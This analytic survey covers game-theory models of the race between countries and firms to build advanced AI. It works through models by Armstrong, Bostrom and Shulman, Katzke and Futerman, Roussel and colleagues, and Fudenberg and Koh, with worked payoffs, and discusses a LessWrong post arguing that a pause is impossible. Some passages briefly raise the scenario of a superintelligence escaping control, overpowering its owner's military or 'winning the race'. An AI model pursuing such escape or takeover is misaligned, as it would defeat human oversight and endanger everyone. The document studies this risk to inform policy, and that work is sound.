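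Shulman and Armstrong doubted that one generation of AI would give its owner a decisive edge over the generation just before it. But an intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a lead of many generations. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI made research ten times as fast, a four-year gap would be worth forty years of ordinary progress. They argued that a country with such a lead might safely disarm even nuclear-armed rivals, with far fewer deaths than it would have taken for the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1945.

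Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, because an intelligence explosion could expose every state to an accident or to domination by the winner. They also expected an AI agreement to be harder to keep. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, but AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both throughout each country. That was truer in 2011 than it is now, when the leading developers depend on very large data centers. A country that breaks a nuclear treaty also faces sanctions, whereas one that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to withstand them. This is the problem of the last round in a repeated game, where nobody can retaliate afterward, although they did not describe it that way.

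Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the prize its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for "complete world domination". According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, this may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, since the winner may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. For rivals deciding whether to hold back, that safety matters more than the domination, because others could still punish a country that was able to conquer most of the world but feared a nuclear strike from the rest.

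In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, members argued over what it would take to get that far ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought a very fast change could do it, especially one that surprised most of the world. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity there is, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought it more likely that somebody would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. His condition is in some tension with unraveling, because an advantage is most likely to be decisive if few people see it coming, but rivals can reason backward only from an event they foresee.

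### A race with only one round

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race with no later rounds. The journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

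If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each faces a simple trade-off. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in $n$. The two effects balance when

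$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

and teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1. With $\mu=1$ and maximal enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time, while five teams cause one 80% of the time. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximal enmity and $\mu=2$, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skimp on safety. Debs and Monteiro found that transparency keeps the peace between states, but the teams in this race have no agreement to violate and no later round in which to punish a violation, so they can learn only how close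 the contest is.

In the model, teams take precautions even when no further rounds will follow, if they wouldn't much mind a rival's victory or if cutting corners would gain them little. If the winner might gain a permanent advantage and use it against everyone else, enmity would approach its maximum, and very little of this restraint would remain unless capability mattered far more than risk-taking.

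The view that the competition has only one round has stayed popular. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. Fishing fleets compete every season, and a fleet that overfishes reduces its own future catch. An AI developer's lead might instead grow with use, and the first developer to reach AGI might make its lead permanent before a second round.

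### Arms control that favors the cheat

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the argument to a much larger audience in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he dismissed hopes for a safety treaty between the United States and China. He reasoned that any government that took the dangers of superintelligence seriously would also understand that a few months' delay could leave it behind permanently. He expected arms control to be "extremely unstable" at that stage because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding.

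Aschenbrenner explained the instability by comparing it with nuclear disarmament. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts, but each kept thousands of warheads. If one had secretly built a hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it. If both had given up all their warheads, a secret hundred would have given one side an overwhelming advantage. He thought an agreement to hold back on AI would resemble total disarmament, since a small secret effort could produce an insurmountable lead.

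The argument depends on how much advantage a small lead gives. Aschenbrenner's main illustration was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so to extend the comparison to China he had to suppose that better sensors could locate submarines and that swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles, which nobody has shown to be possible.

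Aschenbrenner's own plan was for democratic countries to build a lead of perhaps two years. That lead would let them slow down for safety at critical moments, and once their victory was certain they could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. The last-round argument counts against this plan as much as against a treaty. China would have to trust a promise from countries that no longer had any reason to keep it, which is the problem Fearon identified in bargains with a rising power. Aschenbrenner also expected strong incentives to attack rivals' computing centers before one side got far ahead.

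Hunter Ash, quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), drew a starker contrast with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, but Ash argued that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so anyone who waited to see whether a rival had built one would be too late to respond. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, describes the winner's monopoly as almost permanent, which gives each side a reason to deploy an unsafe system first.

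### Victory as an absorbing state

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, tries to derive this view from the theory of repeated games. It argues that every proposal for a coordinated pause relies on the folk theorem, since rivals will hold back only while future play is worth more to them than the gain from cheating. But it holds that the race to superintelligence has an absorbing state, a situation that nobody can leave once it begins. The winner needs only enough capability for its lead to reinforce itself and for the others to give up, which doesn't require being all-powerful.

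The author adds that rivals could not detect a violation in time. A research program can look exactly like ordinary product development or safety work until it crosses the threshold, so no monitoring could establish with confidence that a rival was complying. Each advance also reduces the effort needed to reach the threshold. Both sides know this and grow more suspicious, and the expectation that restraint will fail later makes it unravel now.

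The post argues both that victory ends the game forever and that a player can bring about that ending and profit from it. These two arguments have very different effects on restraint, as a numerical example shows.

### The last round in numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, lasting restraint yields 3 points per round, for a total value of $3/(1-0.9)=30$. The table gives each possible future's value to A from the next round on. Its value today is 0.9 times that amount.

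| From the next round on | Value to A |
|---|---|
| A has won outright | 40 |
| Both hold back for good | 30 |
| An open race, which each wins half the time | 20 |
| Both defect for good | 10 |
| A has lost | 0 |

Suppose first that A can take a single secret step now, while B holds back. The step wins outright with probability $q$. If it fails, B finds out and both defect ever after. A gains by taking the step if

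$$5+0.9\,[40q+10(1-q)]>30,$$

which simplifies to $14+27q>30$, or $q>16/27\approx0.59$. A developer with an even chance of winning would still hold back. But if winning is worth 100 instead of 40, the condition becomes $14+81q>30$, and a chance of about 0.20 is enough.

This assumes that B always discovers a failed attempt. If B discovers it with probability $d$ and A can otherwise return to restraint unnoticed, then, with winning again worth 40, A will hold back only if

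$$d\;\ge\;\frac{2+9q}{18(1-q)}.$$

| Chance that the secret step wins | Chance of discovery needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 59% | nearly 100% |

The figures are the same if A can keep trying until B catches it. On these figures, monitoring does not have to be perfect while the threshold is distant, but it has to improve quickly as the threshold gets closer.

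Now suppose that both players will first be able to cross the threshold in the same round, and that it is common knowledge which round that is. If B does not cross, A gets 40 by crossing and 30 by holding back. If B crosses, A gets 0 by holding back and an even chance of 40 or 0, worth 20 on average, by crossing too. Both therefore cross, and each can expect 20 from that round on. A cautious government might value that even chance at less than 20, but it would still prefer it to certain defeat.

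In the round before, if B holds back, restraint gives A $3+0.9\times20=21$ and defection gives at least $5+0.9\times20=23$. Defection would give more if the head start improved A's odds. If B defects, A gets 19 by defecting and 18 by holding back. Both therefore defect, and the game is worth 19 to each at that point. One round earlier, if B holds back, restraint gives A 20.1 and defection gives 22.1, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With ten rounds to go, each player gets 13.5, whereas steady restraint until the crossing would have given each 26.5.

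The difference between 21 and 23 is small, so a modest penalty could reverse it. If cheating in the round before the race cut A's chance of winning the race from 50% to 44%, A would do no better by cheating than by holding back. But B's response would have to more than cancel A's head start.

Finally, suppose that neither player can choose to start the race. It begins by chance, with probability $h$ after each round, whatever they do. Perhaps a third party makes a breakthrough that everyone can use. Restraint now matters only in rounds before the race begins, so the next round's weight falls from 0.9 to $0.9(1-h)$. Grim trigger needs a weight of at least 0.5 with these payoffs, so restraint holds as long as

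$$0.9(1-h)\ge0.5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad h\le\frac{4}{9}.$$

Two players can thus hold back even if the race has a 44% chance of starting after each round. This holds whether winning is worth 40 or 100, because A will enter the race on the same terms whether or not it has cheated.

### Where the argument for defection holds

Players can sustain cooperation in a game that is certain to end eventually. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* mistakenly states in a footnote that the folk theorem requires a positive chance that the game will last forever. On this view, cooperation has no foundation as long as the chance of victory in each period does not fade away. If $h$ is 10%, the players have less than one chance in 37,000 of getting through a hundred rounds without a race, and no chance of avoiding one forever. They still cooperate, because the loss over the next few rounds deters them from cheating.

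The same footnote also contains the stronger argument, which rests on the difference between a game that ends at random, which the folk theorem can handle, and one that ends "because a player chose to win". The example supports this. The size of the prize has no effect on restraint when the race starts by chance, but when A can start it by cheating, a larger prize lowers the chance of success that A needs from 59% to 20%.

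Whether restraint then unravels all the way back depends on what the rivals know. If both know that a secret step will be worth taking from a certain year on, that year serves as the last round. A rising chance of an accidental race would have the same effect if both knew when it would pass 4/9 for good. The post gives no reason to think rivals share such a date. Its argument can work without one, since Fudenberg and Tirole's firms rush to move first without knowing any last round in advance. In that case, however, restraint collapses only if moving first is valuable enough.

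The claim about monitoring would be enough to defeat restraint if it were true, because in the example cheating with no chance of discovery is worthwhile even if it can never win outright. But the author argues that monitoring cannot provide confidence that a rival is complying, and restraint requires less than that. A 26% chance of catching a failed attempt is enough when the attempt has a 20% chance of winning. Some cheating would also look different from ordinary software work. One reader replied that countries could check whether anyone was building advanced chip factories or giant data centers. The author agreed that these would be much easier to monitor than software, but pointed out that the threshold is a level of capability, which somebody might reach through a better idea without more computing power.

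The post also claims that pausing would be irrational even if the game continued and rivals could verify compliance. Because nobody can know the chances of secret defection and success, it recommends the rule of minimax regret, which is to choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a player got and what the best choice would have given. In the example, the worst case for holding back is that B secretly crosses and wins. A then gets 0 when racing as well would have given it 19, a regret of 19. The worst case for racing is that A's step fails while B is holding back, which leaves A with 14 instead of 30, a regret of 16. The rule therefore narrowly favors racing. If a failed attempt led to a conflict that left A with 0 from the next round on instead of 10, the regret would be 25 and the rule would favor holding back.

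The post gets around this by assuming that winning is worth an astronomical amount while the penalty for being caught is limited, and concedes in a footnote that something as terrible as a nuclear war might change the answer. The conclusion follows mostly from that assumption. Even under that assumption, the post is wrong to call pausing "robustly dominated". A dominated choice is worse whatever the rival does, but A does better by pausing whenever B holds back and A's step would have failed.

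The reader who suggested checking for chip factories and data centers also argued that the AI systems might win the race and every country and person lose, leaving a defector worse off than if it had held back. In the example, if crossing carried a 31% chance of a disaster worth 0, even a step certain to beat B would be worth less than lasting restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise argues that the race becomes a stag hunt if the risk of losing control is high enough.

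The author replied that this risk makes verification harder, since a developer in a pause could claim to be using its computers for safety research and nobody could tell if that was true. A pause would also leave AI development to the most reckless, who worry least about disaster. The reader who had raised the objection conceded that if a pause succeeds in making AI safer, the danger that deterred cheating fades and the temptation to cheat returns. The end of a successful pause could therefore be as unstable as the post claims the whole pause would be.

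### Would winning be decisive?

An advantage can end restraint without lasting forever, but it has to last a long time. In the example, a player that wins outright gets 4 points in every round from then on. Suppose instead that it gets 4 points a round for only ten rounds, after which its rival catches up and both defect for good. Winning is then worth 29.5, slightly less than the 30 that lasting restraint is worth. Each player would hold back at the crossing if it expected the other to, and race if it didn't. The last round would have two equilibria instead of one, so the backward induction would have no single outcome to start from.

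*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gave several reasons to doubt that the first country to develop AGI could dominate the others. One is that progress may come in many small steps. A developer at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. To get far ahead, the leader would have to keep moving faster than its rivals could copy it, and copying is usually easier than advancing the frontier. For example, rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers.

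They can also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reached level 2 or 3, while only level 5 can stop the best-equipped governments. Aschenbrenner feared that weak security would let China steal an automated AI researcher and start an intelligence explosion of its own. If he was right, theft would end an early lead but not the race, because the thief and the victim would both be close to the threshold. A government about to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

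The obvious answer to these doubts is an intelligence explosion, which could take the leader through many levels before anyone copied or attacked it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible if AI keeps finding more efficient ways to train AI and the gains do not shrink with each step. But they argue that such fast progress would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, leaving it with no advantage to use.

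Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize the dispute in a table of payoffs. For advocates of racing, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because the advantage may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true in the strict sense, but a country would still have nothing to lose by racing. It would get 3 either way if its rival held back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival raced, so even a slight suspicion that its rival would race would make racing the better choice. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the payoff from racing alone falls further. If that payoff were 2.5, a country would hold back if it were at least two-thirds sure that its rival would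 too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they also argue that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a permanent advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power before that power noticed and intervened. Governments can keep their launch systems off outside networks, and an attack by miniature drones would probably miss some weapons. Dozens of surviving warheads would be enough for retaliation. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts disagreed about whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. Nuclear deterrence would not protect one company from another, however, so even a secure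 arsenal would leave the race between companies unchanged.

Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, separates the claim that some AI system could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the effort. He finds the second much more doubtful. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to achieve its political aims there. These cases show how hard it is to govern a defeated country, but a winner in AI might not need to govern its rivals. It would only need to keep them from catching up or striking back.

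Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described the hoped-for result as an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies permanently keep the kind of dominance the United States had after the Soviet Union collapsed. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls this a mirage, because other great powers might go to war to prevent it. Critics who give such warnings accept that the advantage could be decisive and argue that this is why pursuing it is dangerous.

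*Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that rivals will act on their beliefs about the prize long before anyone can test those beliefs. Restraint may fail even if only one rival believes the prize is worth racing for. Suppose A thinks winning is worth 40, while B thinks it is worth only 25, less than lasting restraint. B would hold back at the threshold if A did. But A will cross whatever B does, so B will cross too, because it values an even chance of winning at 12.5 and losing at 0.

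## Models in which a shared disaster restores restraint, 2024 to September 2026

A developer that crosses the self-improvement threshold might lose control of what it has built, which would ruin the winner of the race along with the losers. The case for racing assumes instead that a rival's victory is the worst possible outcome. From late 2024 on, several philosophers and economists built game-theory models around the danger of losing control, to find out whether fear of a shared disaster could restrain rivals when fear of retaliation no longer does.

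### A prize that endangers its winner

Katzke and Futerman (2024) made the argument in words in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted the premises of the case for racing, which are that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argued that these premises make a race self-defeating.

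A country that seems about to win the race risks a preventive attack by its rivals, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons if they hope to keep the war small. The leading country could escape this danger if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but one that large would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they still expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage does not remove the problem, because rivals keep up if they can steal the leader's work and have more reason to attack if they can't.

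The premises also make the winner more likely to lose control of its system, because a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves the least time to develop controls. A system that could defeat a superpower's military could also defeat its owner's military. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

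Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In one of their examples, a country thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build, because building carries a 10% risk and holding back carries a 20% risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would also hold back.

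### Four worlds in a single round

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quantify a similar argument. Two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. A country that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A country that wins after pausing causes no catastrophe.

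Their model has four variables. The capability gap, $\Delta$, is the size of the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 to 1, and a country gets 1 if it wins safely and $1-W$ if its rival does. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, $C$, uses the same scale but can be greater than 1. Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, determines how much luck there is in the race. If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner prefers to pause too when

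$$C\;\ge\;\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)P_{\text{lose}}-1.$$

Here $s=0.85$ is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and $P_{\text{lose}}=1/(1+e^{\Delta/\sigma})$ is the frontrunner's chance of losing when both countries choose the same policy. A frontrunner with a large lead has little to gain by racing, so less fear is enough to make it pause. The laggard's condition is the same, except that the frontrunner's chance of winning replaces $P_{\text{lose}}$.

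Suppose the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything ($W=1$) and $\sigma$ is 0.1. Each will then match its rival's pause if it thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If $W$ falls to 0.7, or $\sigma$ rises to 0.2, a ratio of about 0.8 is enough. But at the original values of $W$ and $\sigma$, a country that expects its rival to race will pause only if the ratio is at least 8.9.

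Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "strategic worlds". The table gives the values of $C$ that lead to each world, calculated from their formulas with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$.

| World | Evenly matched countries | Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust: both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
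| Subversion: only the laggard races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

A clear lead thus removes the problem of trust, but the laggard takes advantage of the frontrunner's caution. In both columns, the countries are certain to pause only if they consider catastrophe several times as bad as victory is good.

Nobody knows what value of $C$ governments have in mind. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that it has risen since 2023. These show growing concern, but not whether $C$ is 0.5 or 5. "Pause" also has an unusual meaning in the model. If both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and collects the prize, but does so safely. The countries are therefore choosing between a reckless race and a careful one more than between a race and a moratorium.

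The model has a single round, so it cannot show whether restraint unravels. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a version played over time, countries would pause until the benefit of a little more safety fell below the benefit of getting ahead of the rival. That would bring back the original problem, because each country would want to end its pause slightly before the other did.

In two RAND papers, cooperation also depends on the size of the shared danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They tend to speed up if they think being first is worth more than the risks. If they think the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*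 (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. "Wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse. So does repeating the game, although repetition makes cooperation easier in most games. Root finds that cooperation might become possible once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

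### When the last firm still racing wants to stop

Drew Fudenberg, who had studied preemption with Jean Tirole in the 1980s, returned to the subject with Andrew Koh in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Their model has two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology also creates a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Only progress by the more advanced firm is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they can keep using what they have built without risk.

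In the simplest version, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a constant rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate $\beta$. If one firm has stopped, another month of work raises all of the second firm's future profits by about $\alpha/12$ but brings a chance of about $\lambda/12$ of losing them all, where $\lambda$ is the yearly hazard. The second firm therefore stops once $\lambda$ reaches $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, this happens after 2.3 years.

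Fudenberg and Koh proved that if the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, neither ever continues past this point. Suppose both are still racing when they reach it. If A stops, B will stop at once, because continuing as the only firm racing is no longer worth the risk. A knows this, so it expects to keep its profits in safety if it stops. Continuing would put A in more danger, which would not be worthwhile even if B stood still, so A stops.

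This is backward induction again, but it spreads restraint instead of defection because the last firm still racing makes the final decision and wants to stop. The proof also works for more than two firms. It requires stopping to be permanent, because B might not follow A if B thought A could resume.

The bound does not make the race safe. If the two firms could commit to stopping together, the best time for both would be when the hazard reached $\alpha-\beta$, because each firm's progress also reduces the other's profit. With $\beta=0.25$, that would be after 1.3 years. Competition adds a year of racing, during which the hazard doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. These firms also care only about their own profits, so the deaths of other people would not slow them down.

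### Slow news and stubborn rivals

If a firm does not immediately see that its rival has stopped, the rival takes a risk by stopping first. Until the news arrives, its own technology stands still, its rival takes its customers, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh let the news arrive after a random delay and assume a constant hazard greater than $\alpha$, so that both firms would like to stop immediately if the other did too. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

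$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha},$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the firms discount future profits. In their example, $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ and $r=0.1$, which gives 15 years. Stopping together would be worth ten years of current profit to each firm, and racing forever only 1.2.

The limit of 15 years assumes an extreme hazard of 1 a year, which leaves only a 37% chance of surviving each year. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the limit falls to 2.3 years. If news arrives within the limit, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but each firm still wants the other to stop first. Both may hold out for a while, though not for long if news is fast, because a firm that stops second gains only the extra progress it makes before it learns that the other has stopped.

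Restraint suffers more when each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In the theory of Kreps and colleagues, a small chance that a rival would return favors kept selfish players cooperating. Here, doubt about the rival weakens restraint, because a firm that stops while a crazy rival continues loses its customers and gets no safety in return. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust, which the table shows for the example with a hazard of 1 and an average delay of two years.

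| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | They may stop at once, and racing until disaster becomes less likely as trust grows |

In the middle zone, firms can stop together on an agreed date, but neither will stop first. In the high zone, stopping first is worthwhile. For example, if each firm is 50% likely to be rational, two rational firms race until disaster at most 4.4% of the time.

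The boundaries are low because disaster is so likely in this example that a rational firm will try to prevent it even when the chance of success is small. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the boundaries rise to 64% and 90%. These values also satisfy the paper's condition that the discount rate must exceed $\alpha-\beta$, which the original example violates. A truly crazy rival brings on the disaster whatever the rational firm does. If each firm is 50% likely to be crazy, at least one of them is crazy three times out of four.

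Surprisingly, faster detection can make restraint harder. When two firms agree to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Faster detection makes this cheating less risky, because the cheating firm spends less time in danger before it knows. It also makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner, but that benefit may not be large enough until detection is very fast. In the original example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, they can still stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. Stopping becomes possible again only when detection takes less than about seven months.

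Improving monitoring only partway could therefore end a fragile agreement. In the original example, this can happen only if a firm thinks its rival is roughly 7% to 12% likely to be rational, which is oddly low for a company it hopes to reach an agreement with. But with the lower hazard and higher discount rate, the range is about 57% to 70%, and many real rivals might trust each other about that much.

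All these results assume that the danger disappears when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that remains as long as the technology exists. A firm then pays for going further only through the increase in risk, since it must live with the existing risk anyway, and it stops when

$$\alpha\;\le\;\frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda'$ is the speed at which the hazard is rising. A hazard that is severe but constant no longer stops anyone. Take again a hazard that starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $r=0.1$. The firm would stop after 1.4 years, but if another 0.2 of unavoidable risk is added to every year, it continues for 3.0. Firms that already expect to lose everything have less reason to be careful.

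### Keeping pace with safety

Real developers can pause and resume, and a dangerous model stays dangerous while its developer pauses. Two months later, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) included both facts in a second model. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1, and their progress sets a safety threshold. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below this threshold. Above it, the risk can grow with the distance, and it remains until safety catches up. A disaster again ends both firms' profits. Pacing here means developing at speed $g$, so that capability stays exactly at the safety threshold.

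The hazard may rise as a race continues, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with a single number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing forever, starting from the safety threshold, worth the same to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. Two cutoffs then determine what the firms can do:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-g)\alpha.$$

As before, $\alpha$ is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, with $\alpha$ greater than $\beta$. Profits grow at the rate $\alpha-\beta$ if both firms race and at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ if both pace. The lower cutoff is the growth that each firm gives up when both pace, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, a mutual race is worth more to each firm than mutual pacing. No promise or threat can then sustain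 permanent pacing, because a firm that races alone earns at least as much as it would in a mutual race and faces the same risk, which depends only on the leader's capability.

The upper cutoff applies to a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing down, the firm gives up its own growth, $(1-g)\alpha$, and gets nothing in return from the rival, so it slows down only if the danger it avoids is larger than the growth it gives up. Above this cutoff, racing everywhere and always is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival did not.

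With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both pacing and racing are equilibria at an effective hazard of 0.9. With a discount rate of 3, pacing from the threshold is worth 0.4 to each firm, measured relative to its current profit, and racing is worth 0.3448. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh show this with a firm that is at the safety threshold and has a lead of 0.1. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the firm gets 0.3396, which is less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start.

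If the rival doesn't follow, slowing down lowers this firm's payoff by only about 1.5%. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the firm's payoff is 0.3699. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the firm thinks the chance that the rival will follow is more than about 17%. At this level of danger, restraint could begin with one developer that was only mildly optimistic about the other.

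The danger has to be very large, though, to restrain firms whose profits grow as quickly as AI developers hope. If one unit of time in the example is two years, a year at full speed multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7 when its rival stands still, and the two cutoffs correspond to a 22% and a 39% chance of disaster each year. A developer that thought the yearly risk was 5% would race. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

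Faster safety research would also help, because firms would give up less growth by keeping pace with it. At $g=0.9$, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Higher risk and greater patience also favor pacing. But when the risk rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

The leader's choice also depends on the starting point. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, restraint would mean giving up growth for a long time while still exposed to disaster, so the leader races forever instead. Restraint that is worthwhile this year may therefore no longer be so after two more years of racing.

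### How long a model can stay hidden

So far the firms pace without threatening each other. Fudenberg and Koh also show when grim trigger works, with an endless race as the punishment. They assume that the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, however far capabilities get ahead. Racing is then the best reply to a racing rival, so the threat is credible. Firms that start level on the safety threshold can then sustain permanent pacing exactly when it is worth at least as much to them as a mutual race. The condition includes no gain from cheating, because a rival that sees everything responds before the cheater gains anything.

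Developers usually work on a model privately before they release it. In a further version, a new model is deployed after a fixed lag, and only then does it become visible, earn profits and create risk. A firm that cheats can race unseen during the lag. By the time its rival responds, the cheater has a lead that the rival cannot close, even at full speed.

In the example with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever deployed models exceed the safety threshold, the longest lag that still permits pacing is 0.61 units of time. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.3448, the same as a mutual race. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises toward 0.4167. At lags above 0.61, it exceeds 0.4, the value of pacing, and the agreement fails. The table gives the longest lag for other hazards.

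| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag that permits pacing | The same lag if one unit of time is two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 15 months |
| 1 or more | any | any |

Firms that see only a moderate danger therefore need to learn of each other's progress within a few months. If the hazard is below 0.5, even instant information would not help. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

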